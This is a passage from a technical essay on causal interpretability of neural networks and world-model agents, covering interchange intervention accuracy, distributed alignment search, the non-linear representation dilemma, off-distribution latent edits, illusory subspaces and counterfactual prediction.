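| 4 steps | door open, 9 steps | short route | short route |

Donors have to differ in the variables that the edit is supposed to leave alone. If they all had the same route length, even an edit that copied the entire memory would pass.

### Scoring the swaps

Few trained networks match a simple model perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network does what the simple model predicts. For $N$ pairs of runs,

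$$
\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\text{network's action after swap } i = \text{simple model's action after swap } i\bigr].
$$

This number can be misleading. Suppose a researcher tests 100 pairs. In 80 of them the simple model predicts no change, because the door is in the same state in both runs or because the long route has nine steps. All 80 pass. In the other 20 it predicts a change, and 10 pass. The accuracy is 90%, but an edit that did nothing would have scored 80%, and half of the tests that could have shown the door's influence failed.

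Such proportions can easily arise by accident. If open and closed doors were equally common, and so were four-step and nine-step routes, three quarters of randomly chosen pairs would predict no change. Those pairs are still worth running, since an edit that disrupts the agent's behavior will fail them. But the rates for the two kinds of pairs (here 100% and 50%) should be reported separately.

Another remedy is to compare the result with a baseline. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested four simple causal models of how Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, decides whether a price lies between two bounds. The two that check the price against one or both bounds reached accuracies of 0.90 and 0.86. The two that use the midpoint of the range or the range as a whole reached 0.70 and 0.72, only about 0.1 better than swapping a randomly chosen part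 of the state. That baseline was about 0.60 for these two models, compared with 0.50 for the models that check bounds, because their swaps flip the correct answer less often.

### Finding a variable that is spread across neurons

The door agent conveniently keeps $D$ in a number of its own. Trained networks tend to spread a variable over many neurons and to use each neuron for several variables. Geiger and Wu's paper illustrates the problem with a tiny network that computes whether two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are both 1:

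$$
h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2 \sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1 \sin 20^\circ + x_2 \cos 20^\circ,
$$

with the answer "true" when $h_1 + h_2 > 1.8$. Suppose we try to switch the first input on by copying $h_1$ from the input (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1). The sum becomes 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54 and the network answers "false", although with both inputs on it should answer "true". If we instead rotate the pair $(h_1, h_2)$ back by 20°, swap the first coordinate and rotate forward again, the sum is 1.88 and the answer is right. The network did have a variable for the first input, but at an angle to its neurons.

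Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation. For a single variable and a single donor, the edited state is

$$
s' = R^{-1}\bigl[(I - P)\,R\,s + P\,R\,s_{\text{donor}}\bigr],
$$

where $s$ is the state under study, $R$ is an orthogonal matrix (a rotation), $I$ is the identity matrix, and $P$ keeps the first $k$ rotated coordinates and zeroes the rest. If the columns of $U$ are the $k$ directions in the original state that correspond to those coordinates, the formula becomes $s' = s + UU^\top(s_{\text{donor}} - s)$. The edit takes on the donor's position within the learned subspace and leaves every direction at right angles to it alone. During the search the network's weights stay frozen. Gradient descent adjusts only $R$, so that the network's output after each swap moves towards the simple model's answer. The researcher chooses $k$ in advance, though Wu and colleagues developed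 a version, Boundless DAS, that learns it.

In a Dreamer agent, the natural place for this intervention is the memory $h_t$, because rotating the discrete code $z_t$ works no better than adding vectors to it.

Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, so that (A, A, B, B) counts as a match and (A, B, C, C) does not. They compared three simple models that all solve the task perfectly, so behaviour alone could not show which one the network used. At the first layer, the model that checks each pair for equality and then compares the results reached an IIA of up to 100%, compared with 60% for the best brute-force search over groups of neurons. A model whose only intermediate variable was the identity of the first object stayed at about 50%, the chance level.

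Their second experiment shows that a subspace can score perfectly for a variable without storing the variable itself. They trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another, and found a subspace with 100% IIA for the variable "this word entails that word". They then searched inside the subspace and found that it split almost perfectly into the identities of the two words, so later layers must have worked out the relation from those identities. Similarly, a subspace that passes every test for "door open" might hold the position of a bolt and the type of lock, from which the actor works out whether the door is open.

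Because DAS trains the subspace on the answers it is later tested for, it can also find directions that do more than the network's own variable does. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares trained directions with copying the whole state. At the network's readout, copying the whole state gives the network's accuracy on the donor inputs, with a median between 0.93 and 0.97 depending on the model. Trained directions reached medians of 0.96 to 1.00. A trained direction's effect exceeded a set threshold in 1,103 cases. Its accuracy was significantly higher than that of whole-state copying in 555 of them and significantly lower in 13. Copying a small part of the donor's state should not reproduce more of the donor's behaviour than copying all of it, so the excess must come from the training. When both methods get every pair right, accuracy cannot show this excess, and effect sizes have to be compared.

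*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) runs the procedure in the other direction, fixing the alignment and training the network's weights until swaps have the effects that the simple model predicts. An agent trained this way would have a known door variable, which would be useful for checking whether DAS can find it, but the agent would no longer be the original one.

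### With a free choice of map, too many explanations pass

DAS uses only rotations. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this restriction, but the door agent shows what can go wrong without it.

A rival explanation has no door variable. Its intermediate variable $E$ is true when either the door is open or the long route has nine steps, but not both. The agent takes the short route if $E$ is true or if the long route has nine steps. This odd rule gives the right action in all four situations.

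Interventions on $m$ expose it. Take the last row of the table, where the donor run has an open door and a nine-step route, so $E$ is false. Copying $E$ into the run with a four-step route should send the agent the long way round, but copying $m$ changes nothing, since $m$ is 0.9 in both runs. Now let the map be anything reversible, and define a new coordinate

$$
e = \begin{cases} m & \text{if } n = 4 \\ 1.1 - m & \text{if } n = 9. \end{cases}
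$$

In the donor run, $e$ is 0.2. Copying this value into the run with the four-step route and translating it back gives $m = 0.2$, and the agent takes the long route, as the rival explanation predicts. Its predictions also hold for every other pair of runs. The rival explanation therefore has an IIA of 100%, which no rotation of the memory can give it. The original explanation also has an IIA of 100% on the same unaltered agent.

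In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that, with no limit on the alignment map, any network perfectly matches any algorithm for its task under all swaps of values that inputs can produce. They assume that the set of possible inputs is countable, that every layer preserves all information about the input, that each layer has at least one state leading to each possible output, that the network is large enough for the algorithm to fit, and that the network solves the task.

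The proof builds the map layer by layer. With countably many inputs, a layer reaches only countably many states. Since there are uncountably many real numbers, the map can assign new coordinates to these states so that no two states share a value on any coordinate. Each coordinate then identifies both the whole state and the input, so it can stand for any variable of any algorithm. Swapping a coordinate between runs generally produces a combination that no input produces. The map must send that combination back to some state of the network, but nothing determines which one, so the proof assigns it an unused state from which the network gives the answer the algorithm requires. In effect, the map contains the algorithm's answers and the network only outputs them.

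World models don't fully meet the proof's assumptions. The proof covers deterministic networks without loops, whereas Dreamer samples its code and feeds its memory back into itself. A latent state may also lose information about the image, as IRIS's 16-token codes did when they dropped the player. I don't find this very reassuring, though, because the rival explanation of the door agent took so little to construct.

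Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. They replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network and repeated the experiment on pairs of objects. With rotations, accuracy for the model that checks both pairs had fallen sharply by the third layer, but with the flexible map it was close to perfect at every layer. The flexible map's accuracy still exceeded 80% on an untrained network with random weights. They then tested Pythia, a family of language models, on a task in which the model must name the person who receives an object. The version with 410 million parameters began to succeed only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map reached nearly 100% IIA throughout training, including before the first step. IIA with rotations followed the model's actual ability much more closely.

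The flexible map failed for the explanation based on the identity of the first object, where its score stayed near 50%. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map's limited capacity, so a perfect map may exist without being easy to find. They call the resulting problem, which arose earlier with probes, the non-linear representation dilemma. Allowing only rotations may miss variables that the network stores in some other way, but a high score is uninformative if any map is allowed, and they know of no principled way to set a limit between these extremes.

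### Which maps should count

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem. They also accept that a network implements, in a minimal sense, every algorithm for which a map exists, because the map would in principle let someone control the network in that algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such implementation explains the network's behaviour. We usually want a good explanation to predict what the system will do in new cases as well as account for recorded ones, and they argue that a map can support such predictions only if it picks out variables native to how the system works.

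One example is a child who can judge whether two shapes match, whether two facial expressions match, and whether those two answers agree. If the child is comparing relations, the same algorithm should still work when arrows replace the faces. If it doesn't, the child had at best a narrower notion of sameness.

A researcher can therefore test a map by fitting it on some situations and measuring IIA on different ones. The flexible maps failed this test in one of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments, where accuracy was low on sentences with names that were absent from training. The rotations that Wu and colleagues found in Alpaca passed. When they fitted one on the price range from $5.49 to $8.49 and tested it on $2.51 to $5.51, accuracy went from 0.94 to 0.95. The same search on a language model with random weights reached at most 69% accuracy, barely above the 66% from always guessing the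 most common answer, and accuracy dropped to zero on the transfer tests.

The door agent's two explanations differ in the same way. Suppose a seven-step route worth 3 appears. With the original map, we can still read the door from $m$. The rival's map was defined only for four and nine steps, and nothing in the agent indicates whether to flip $m$ at seven.

I find this reply convincing but incomplete. It sets no standard for how far a map must transfer. A failed transfer is also ambiguous, since the map may be contrived or the agent may use a different mechanism in the new levels. And Geiger, Harding and Icard concede that, to explain just one fixed behaviour of one system, it would be hard to ask for more than a causally consistent map. The original objection therefore still applies to an explanation of a single recorded choice, unless the explanation also makes claims about other situations.

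The reply also doesn't settle whether rotations are enough. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, but they cite small recurrent networks that do. These networks, trained to repeat a sequence of symbols, encode a symbol's position in the size of a vector and its identity in the direction. Dreamer's memory is also recurrent, so a search limited to rotations could miss a variable there. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction on the search to differ between kinds of systems and tasks. Wu and colleagues warn that a failed search does not prove that a variable is absent.

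Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, see no consensus on which of several related definitions suits which situation. They propose a stricter one, in which every mechanism of the simple model must correspond to an identifiable part of the network. For the door agent, the step from $D$ and $L$ to the action would need its own counterpart in the network, even if swaps produce the right actions. We do not yet know how often real networks meet this condition.

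### Matching a variable over time

So far the door agent has made one choice from one memory state. A recurrent agent updates its memory at every step, which makes a loop. The usual treatment is to unroll the loop into a chain with a separate copy of each variable for each time step, as Geiger, Harding and Icard briefly mention. The simple model then needs a door variable $D_t$ for every step and a rule for computing $D_{t+1}$ from $D_t$ and the new observation. The alignment must hold at every step, and an edit at one step must have the right consequences at later ones.

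This is much harder to satisfy. In the earlier example, we set $m$ to 0.2 once, and it climbed back as the agent kept seeing an open door. With a four-step route ahead, any value up to 0.6 counts as "closed". Two of the values on the way up, 0.20 and 0.54, therefore count as "closed", and the agent makes the same observation after each. But 0.20 is followed by 0.34, which is still closed, while 0.54 is followed by 0.61, which is open. No rule that uses only "closed" and that observation can give both results.

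The two-valued door variable therefore explains the agent's choice at the fork but not how its memory changes on the way there. A researcher who measured only the action immediately after each swap would miss this limitation. To explain those changes too, the simple model would need a finer variable, such as a degree of confidence.

In an RSSM the variable may also be split between $h_t$ and $z_t$, so the alignment has to cover both and a swap has to replace both. The variable may also move to other directions over time, as the patched effect in *Compact but Moving* did, so a rotation fitted at one step might miss it a few steps later. Fitting a new map at each step would deal with this, but every additional map makes it easier to fit a wrong explanation. A reasonable compromise would be to fit one map on some time steps and test it on others.

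Accuracy over time also needs a definition, because the same agent can have different per-step and whole-sequence accuracy. If the agent's action matches the prediction 95% of the time at each step, and the errors are independent, a ten-step sequence matches in full only about 60% of the time.

*Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) applies a related approach to reinforcement learning. The method adds a small random shift to each action before the environment receives it and records the episode's total reward. It then learns maps from the full sequence of states and shifts to a small causal model of the reward, which shows what aspects of the states and actions mattered most for performance. Because the interventions do not change the agent's internal states, two agents with the same policy but different latent states would produce the same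 data. The method can therefore explain why a policy achieves the reward it does, but not which latent variable led to a particular action.

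## Whether edited latent states stay within the model's normal range

Scoring a swap against a simple model makes sense only if the network still works in its usual way after the swap, and it may not. Suppose a researcher edits the maze agent's latent state to move the enemy from the right to the left, and the agent steps right. If the edited state resembles those the agent reaches in ordinary play, this step is evidence about how it ordinarily chooses. But if no sequence of images would produce that state, the same step may come from a part of the network that has never affected a real choice, and the researcher can't tell the two cases apart from the action alone.

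A state is on-distribution when it resembles the states the model reaches by itself on inputs like its training data. Edits often produce off-distribution states, for a geometric reason.

### Why swaps leave the normal range

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove the point for a case small enough to draw. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius $r$ around a centre $c$. Two of them, $c + (r, 0)$ and $c + (0, r)$, lie on its edge. Keep the first coordinate of one and take the second coordinate from the other, and the result is $c + (r, r)$, whose distance from the centre is

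$$
\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41\,r ,
$$

which is outside the disc.

This is the worst case. If the states are spread evenly over the disc, only about one random swap in ten ends outside it. The general version of the proof shows that swaps never leave a set of states exactly when the set contains every combination of individually possible coordinate values. Any such combination can be built by starting from a natural state and copying in each value from a natural state that has it. If no swap leaves the set, the finished combination must belong to it. Among convex shapes, only a box with its sides parallel to the axes meets this condition. The rotation that DAS learns could align a tilted box with the axes, but it doesn't help with a disc, which keeps its shape when rotated.

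The latent states of an RSSM probably don't include every combination of individually normal values. Training pushes the memory $h$ to predict the code $z$, so most codes are improbable given any particular memory. Copying $z$ from a donor run while leaving $h$ unchanged therefore tends to create a pair that the model would rarely reach.

Grant and colleagues also measured three kinds of edit in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They added mean-difference vectors, replaced states with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and swapped subspaces found by Boundless DAS in the Alpaca price task. Each edited state had a corresponding natural state that the edit was supposed to imitate. They compared the edited and natural states using the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance the points in one set must move to match the other set. For all three kinds of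 edit, this distance exceeded the baseline for natural states, even where the edits had the intended effect on behaviour.

The sparse-autoencoder result applies to full reconstructions, and an edit that adds back the reconstruction error should stay closer to the model's normal range. As Grant and colleagues stress, the measurements also do not show that the earlier conclusions about these models were wrong, because an edited state can be unusual without affecting those conclusions.

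### Harmless and pernicious divergence

The easiest harmless case involves a single matrix. If the next layer multiplies the state by $W$, and the unusual part of the edit is a vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$, then

$$
W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh ,
$$

and nothing after that layer can differ. The set of such vectors is the null space of $W$. Grant and colleagues extend the idea to whole networks: a change belongs to the behavioural null space if adding it to any state in a chosen set leaves the final output as it was.

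Whether a divergence from natural states is harmless depends on the claim being tested as well as the edit. Suppose the maze agent's state has a number whose sign records which side the enemy is on and whose size grows with the brightness of the level. The actor uses only the sign. Copying that number from a dark level into a bright one creates a combination that never occurs naturally, but the actor responds just as it would to a natural state with the enemy on that side. The edit is therefore a fine test of whether the enemy's side matters to the actor, but it would be a poor test of a claim about an intermediate layer that responds to the size.

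Pernicious divergence activates what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways, parts of the network that stay inactive on natural states but influence the output after an edit. Their example has a four-number state $(a, b, c, d)$ and three units:

$$
\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \max(0,\; 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d - 0.5) \\
u_2 &= \max(0,\; b - 0.5) \\
u_3 &= \max(0,\; a + b - c - d)
\end{aligned}
$$

The network outputs "A" when the units add up to more than zero. The natural A states are (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates $u_1$, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates $u_2$. The natural B states, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), activate no units. The mean difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network outputs "A", but only because the edit raises $u_3$ to 0.5, and $u_3$ is zero for every natural state. A researcher who looked only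 at the output would wrongly conclude that the edit shows how the network recognises A.

One possible remedy is to project the edited state back onto the region between the natural A states. Here that gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), $u_3$ falls to zero, and the answer is no longer "A". Grant and colleagues take this as confirmation that the divergence caused the change. However, an average of natural states is not necessarily natural. The projected point is the average of the two natural A states, but the network never produces it, and it does not count as an A.

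An edit can also cause what Grant and colleagues call dormant behavioural changes, which appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, a separate context input can push the answer to a third class, C. Without the edit, this never happens while the input is below 1. After the edit, the answer is "A" up to 0.75 and "C" above it, so tests run only at low values of the input would miss this change. Similarly, an edit to the maze agent that seems to move the enemy as intended in empty corridors might have a different effect in a room with a key. Grant and colleagues recommend testing edits in several contexts, but acknowledge that nobody can test all of them.

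### Training edits to stay close to natural states

DAS chooses its subspace by whether the network gives the right answer after a swap, so nothing discourages it from using a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues add a penalty, the counterfactual latent loss. For each swap they collect natural states that already have the variable values the edited state should have, and average them to get a target $h_{\text{CL}}$. The loss on an edited state $\hat h$ is

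$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat h - h_{\text{CL}} \rVert_2^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h_{\text{CL}}) ,
$$

and the search minimises $\epsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{DAS}}$, where $\epsilon$ sets the weight of the penalty. For the maze agent, $h_{\text{CL}}$ would be the average of many real moments with the enemy on the left and the exit where it is now.

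In the Alpaca task, small values of $\epsilon$ reduced the divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. The other test used an artificial dataset of ten classes arranged on a grid, with the loss applied only within the subspaces of interest. The divergence along the two relevant dimensions was 0.032 with ordinary DAS and 0.007 with the new loss alone, and both had accuracies above 99%. The loss also helped when Grant and colleagues fitted the alignment on one cluster of classes and tested it on another. Across 30 fitted alignments, differences in divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the held-out classes.

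That link to transfer is the best reason to care about divergence, because transfer to new situations also distinguishes a good alignment map from a contrived one. But the evidence for the link comes from a small synthetic problem. The loss reduces every divergence, harmless or not, and a small divergence can still activate a hidden pathway. The loss also pulls edited states towards averages, which is risky, as the four-number example shows.

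### The dispute over illusory subspaces

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a subspace edit can produce the right behaviour for the wrong reason. Their toy network takes a number $x$, computes three hidden units $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs $0 \cdot x + 2 \cdot 0 + 1 \cdot x = x$. The signal travels through the third unit, since the first varies with the input but does not affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

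When we run the network on $x = 1$ and copy in a value from a donor run on $x = 5$, all three edits below give the donor's answer.

| What the edit copies | Hidden state | Output | Distance from the nearest natural state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| The whole hidden state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 | 0 |
| The third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 | 2.83 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 | 2.45 |

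The last edit produces the illusion. The two runs differ along (1, 1, 0) only because the first unit differs, but copying that difference also moves the second unit, which changes the output. The direction combines the first unit, which carries the information but is disconnected from the output, with the second, which is dormant but can affect the output. Copying the difference along either unit alone would not change the output.

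In the conference version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) looked for this in GPT-2 Small. The model reads an unfinished sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives milk to someone. It should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Earlier research had found that the model relies on a signal about which of the two positions the repeated name occupies. Using DAS, Makelov and colleagues found a direction for this signal inside one layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that the main flow of information can bypass. Patching that direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. After they removed the part of the direction that later computation provably ignores, the reduction was 13.5%. Patching the MLP's entire activation did not reduce the preference and, if anything, slightly strengthened it.

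For comparison, they took a direction from the residual stream, the main channel that every later layer reads. Removing the ignored part of this direction hardly changed its effect, lowering the reduction from 140.7% to 127.5%. A reduction above 100% means that the preference reverses on average.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the word "illusion". Atticus Geiger, who led the development of DAS, co-authored both the reply and the conference paper. The reply's main objection is that the test of removing the ignored part would also classify good directions as illusions. In the toy network, (0, 0, 1) picks out only the third unit, which is the one that really carries the signal. But part of this direction lies in the null space of the output weights, because raising the third unit by 2 and lowering the second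 by 1 leaves the output unchanged. With that part removed, the patch from $x = 5$ gives 1.8 instead of 5, a loss of 80% of the effect.

Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from language models. The MLP direction reversed GPT-2's choice in only 4.2% of cases, on a task the model gets right 91.6% of the time, and they regard this as a failure to find anything. They repeated the search and got similar numbers, about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. A second experiment, on factual recall, had trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so a direction could succeed by encoding only "give the donor's answer".

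These criticisms weaken the case that researchers who use DAS properly will often be misled. Researchers who report interchange intervention accuracy on new examples would have discarded the MLP direction, but those who report changes in preference, as many patching studies do, might have published it, since 46.7% is a large effect for one component. The toy example still stands, because the reply doesn't dispute that copying (1, 1, 0) works through a unit that is otherwise always zero. Wu and colleagues regard this as a discovery about the network's geometry, but it doesn't explain why the network gave a particular answer, because the network never uses that route without the intervention.

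The table also shows that we cannot tell whether an edit is misleading from its distance to natural states, because the misleading edit is closer to them than the sensible one. The two edits differ in whether the unit that produced the effect also varies in natural runs.

Makelov and colleagues recommend editing at bottlenecks, places that all later computation depends on. In Dreamer, the pair $(h_t, z_t)$ is a bottleneck for the actor, but $h_t$ alone is not. Editing at a bottleneck lowers the risk but can't remove it, since the problem also occurs in the toy network, whose hidden layer is a complete bottleneck. World-model agents meet both conditions for the problem. Their latent states contain varying information that the actor may ignore, such as the colour of the walls, and the actor's response to directions in which the states do not vary was never tested during training.

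### Moving along the curve of natural states

If natural states lie on a curve, an edit could follow that curve. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tried this in the language model Llama 3.1 and in a recurrent world model they trained on Mountain Car, a control task in which a car in a valley must rock back and forth to build enough momentum to climb out. The agent can push the car left, push it right or do nothing.

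The world model predicts the next video frame. An encoder turns each 128 × 128 frame into 64 numbers, and a recurrent network combines these with the action and its own memory. A decoder outputs the change from the current frame to the next. Wurgaft and colleagues recorded the encoder's output over 100 episodes of partly random driving. They divided the car's positions into 100 bins, averaged the states in each bin, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. The curve bends into a loop, so the wall at the far left of the track and the goal on the right have neighbouring states.

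They then edited the state in 20 steps from position −0.4, near the bottom of the valley, to 0.4, near the goal. One set of edits followed the straight line between the two states $s_0$ and $s_1$, and the other followed the curve:

$$
s_{\text{line}}(t) = (1-t)\,s_0 + t\,s_1, \qquad s_{\text{curve}}(t) = \gamma\bigl((1-t)\,p_0 + t\,p_1\bigr),
$$

where $\gamma(p)$ is the point on the curve for position $p$, and $t$ runs from 0 to 1. Along the curve, the decoded frames show the car driving smoothly up the hill. Along the line, the car is blurred or its position ambiguous for the middle part of the path, and then it jumps to the end point. Halfway between "car in the valley" and "car at the top", then, the straight-line state does not mean "car halfway up". The straight-line method is the same as adding a fraction of a mean-difference vector, so that common technique would fail here even though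 both of its end points are natural.

Wurgaft and colleagues found that distances along the curve correlate at 0.99 with distances between the corresponding "behaviours", compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. They also searched for paths of states that would give a natural sequence of behaviours, starting each search from the straight line between two end points. Over 30 pairs of end points, the straight lines were on average 2.22 away from the curve and the resulting paths were 0.29 away.

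These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. "Behaviour" here is a probability distribution over positions, which Wurgaft and colleagues compute from the edited state by measuring how close it is to the typical state for each position. A state with a natural distribution must therefore be near the curve, almost by definition. The decoded frames are better evidence because the model produces them in its own later computation. The experiment also has no actor, and it edits the encoder's output, not the recurrent memory. It shows that straight-line edits can spoil a world model's predictions of the next frame, but not how they affect an agent's choices.

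The language-model experiments do measure the models' own outputs. Wurgaft and colleagues edited Llama 3.1's latent state to move it from one weekday to another. Edits along a curved path took the output through the days in order, while edits along a straight path skipped some. Across four such tasks, outputs under curved edits were on average 2.8 times closer to natural outputs than those under straight edits. Part of this advantage may come from the procedure, because the straight edits replaced the whole state at the edited point in the text, while the curved edits replaced only its 64 main dimensions.

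*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) shows that an edit can produce the intended change while distorting another part of the prediction. A small Llama model was given long lists of random numbers, from which it learned to predict the mean and spread of the next one. A straight-line edit from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700 passed through 500, but it made the predicted spread much too wide along the way. Following the curve formed by the model's normal states kept the spread closer to its proper value. A researcher who measured only the mean would have called the straight edit a success. Similarly, an edit that moves an enemy in an agent's world model could also make its predicted position less certain, so that the agent hesitates because of the uncertainty rather than the enemy's new position.

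Fitting such a curve requires knowing which variable to follow and having states labelled with its value. Position in Mountain Car is a single number, but an enemy, an exit and a key would require a surface with several dimensions and many more recorded states to cover it. The Mountain Car curve also averages over velocity, so each state on it has the velocity typical for that position, and an edit along the curve may also change the car's speed.

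### What a researcher can check in an RSSM

An RSSM has a built-in measure of how well its two halves agree, the divergence between its prior and posterior distributions over codes. WorldModelLens, the library by Challagundla and colleagues, reports it as "surprise":

$$
\text{surprise}_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(z \mid h_t, x_t)\,\big\|\,p(z \mid h_t)\bigr).
$$

An edited code $z'$ is a single value, so the natural counterpart is $-\log p(z' \mid h_t)$, which is large when the edited code is improbable given the memory. In DreamerV3, the 1% of uniform probability limits each of the code's 32 variables to a contribution of about 8, so it makes sense to count the variables near this limit as well as look at the total.

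A good edit can still produce a high surprise value, because real events such as an enemy coming round a corner are surprising too. A high value is also expected if the researcher edits the memory while the agent keeps receiving real images, since the screen still shows the enemy in its old place. The fair comparison is with the surprise when an enemy really appears or disappears. A low value shows only that the code fits the memory, and both may be strange in matching ways.

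Another check is to record many states from ordinary play and measure how far the edited state is from its nearest neighbours, using the same distance for new, unedited states as the baseline. The choice of measure matters a good deal. WorldModelLens includes the Mahalanobis distance,

$$
d(s) = \sqrt{(s - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s - \mu)} ,
$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the recorded states and $\Sigma$ their covariance. This treats the states as one cloud that is densest in the middle. On a loop like Mountain Car's, the middle would get a perfect score although no real state is anywhere near it. Distances to individual neighbours avoid that problem, but in a state of many hundreds of numbers, irrelevant ones can swamp the few that the actor uses.

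Grant and colleagues suggest a procedure that takes the later computation into account. It finds the natural states nearest to the edited one, fits a flat surface through them, and projects the edited state onto it. The leftover vector $v$ is the unnatural part of the edit. The procedure then adds $v$ to many natural states and records the largest change in output. If the output measured is the actor's, a negligible change would mean that the unnatural part probably did not alter the action. The result holds only for the states in the test set, so the procedure can miss dormant changes.

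If the model has a decoder, the researcher can also decode the edited state into an image, re-encode it, and check whether the enemy is still where the edit put it. This would have exposed the straight-line edits in Mountain Car, where the blur was visible even before re-encoding. But a decoder may produce an ordinary image from a strange state, and the actor receives the state rather than the image. A single image also gives little information about the memory. Because the RSSM's encoder takes $h_t$ as an input, the edited memory can help restore the edited code, which makes the check too easy to pass. A stricter check would decode a whole sequence and re-encode it from an unedited starting memory.

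The most informative comparison is with a real alteration. The researcher moves the enemy in the simulator, lets the model encode the altered scene, and obtains a reference state $s^*$. One can then ask how much of the distance the edit has covered, for instance with

$$
1 - \frac{\lVert s' - s^* \rVert}{\lVert s - s^* \rVert} ,
$$

which is 1 if the edited state $s'$ matches the reference and 0 if it is no closer than the original $s$. Comparing the actor's outputs for $s'$ and $s^*$ is useful as well, though a hidden pathway can produce the right action, so agreement there is not enough.

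This requires a simulator that can change one thing and replay the preceding frames consistently. Two encodings of the same scene also differ, because the model samples its code, so even a perfect edit would score below 1. A narrow edit should not match $s^*$ completely, because moving a real enemy may also change its shadow, the part of the wall it hides and the agent's estimate of danger. To test whether position alone matters, the edit has to leave some of those unchanged, so the resulting state will be somewhat unnatural by design.

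### When an unusual state is a fair test

Suppose the enemy and the exit were on opposite sides in every training level. Fleeing the enemy and heading for the exit would then predict the same step in every natural state. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher has to put the enemy and the exit on the same side. Any state that represents this is off-distribution, so a rule that allowed only natural states would prevent the test. The counterfactual latent loss would not help either, because there are no natural states with that combination to average.

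Such a state is unusual because the situation is unusual, not because the edit was clumsy. If the question is what the agent would do in a level of the new kind, the right standard is the state the model would produce for such a level. The researcher can build a few of these levels, encode them, and check whether the edited states resemble the encoded ones. If they do, it is not a problem that the edited states are far from the training states.

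Sometimes researchers want to study unnatural states. As Grant and colleagues point out, someone who claims that the network ignores a certain direction may want to push the state far along it and confirm that nothing happens. Testing a claim about how the actor would respond to a corrupted memory may also require an unnatural state. But an edit of this kind cannot by itself explain an ordinary choice. If the agent steps towards the exit when enemy and exit are on the same side, that supports the exit explanation for the earlier levels only if the same parts of the network produced the step in both cases. The researcher can look for this by recording which of the actor's units are active after the edit, and whether any of them were inactive throughout ordinary play.

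## Hidden randomness and what would have happened otherwise

Even when an edited latent state is ordinary, chance can make the edit's effect seem larger than it is. Suppose an enemy in the maze turns towards the agent with probability 0.3, whatever the colour of the walls. A researcher edits the wall colour in an RSSM's latent state and compares one imagined rollout from the original state with one from the edited state. The model samples fresh codes for each rollout, so the enemy turns in exactly one of them with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, and in those cases the edit will seem to have changed the enemy's behaviour even though it had no effect on it.

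Averaging over many rollouts solves this if the question is what usually happens when the wall colour changes. It doesn't help with a question about one episode, such as whether the enemy would have turned this time if the walls had been blue.

### Pearl's three steps

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, illustrate the difference with a recorded drive. A car approaches an intersection, and a red car then emerges from a side street. What would the camera have recorded if the first car had accelerated? The red car would still have emerged. But a world model that receives only the frames before the intersection and the new trajectory has no information about the red car, so it may well predict an empty road. The two predictions are

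$$
p(Y \mid H, a') \qquad \text{and} \qquad p(Y_{a'} \mid H, F^+),
$$

where $H$ is the history before the change, $a'$ is the alternative action, $Y$ is the video that follows, and $F^+$ is what the camera actually recorded afterwards. Only the prediction on the right uses $F^+$. Pearl's procedure for computing it has three steps:

1. Abduction: infer the hidden circumstances of the episode from everything observed, including the outcome.
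2. Action: make the change.
3. Prediction: run the episode again under the same hidden circumstances.

Zhang and colleagues tested two driving world models in the simulator CARLA, which can replay the same traffic while the camera car drives differently. The models' direct predictions failed to match the replays. The predictions improved substantially when the team projected the recorded scene into the new camera position and used the models to fill in only what the recording had not shown. The traffic follows a fixed script because the test is so short that other drivers would have little time to react.

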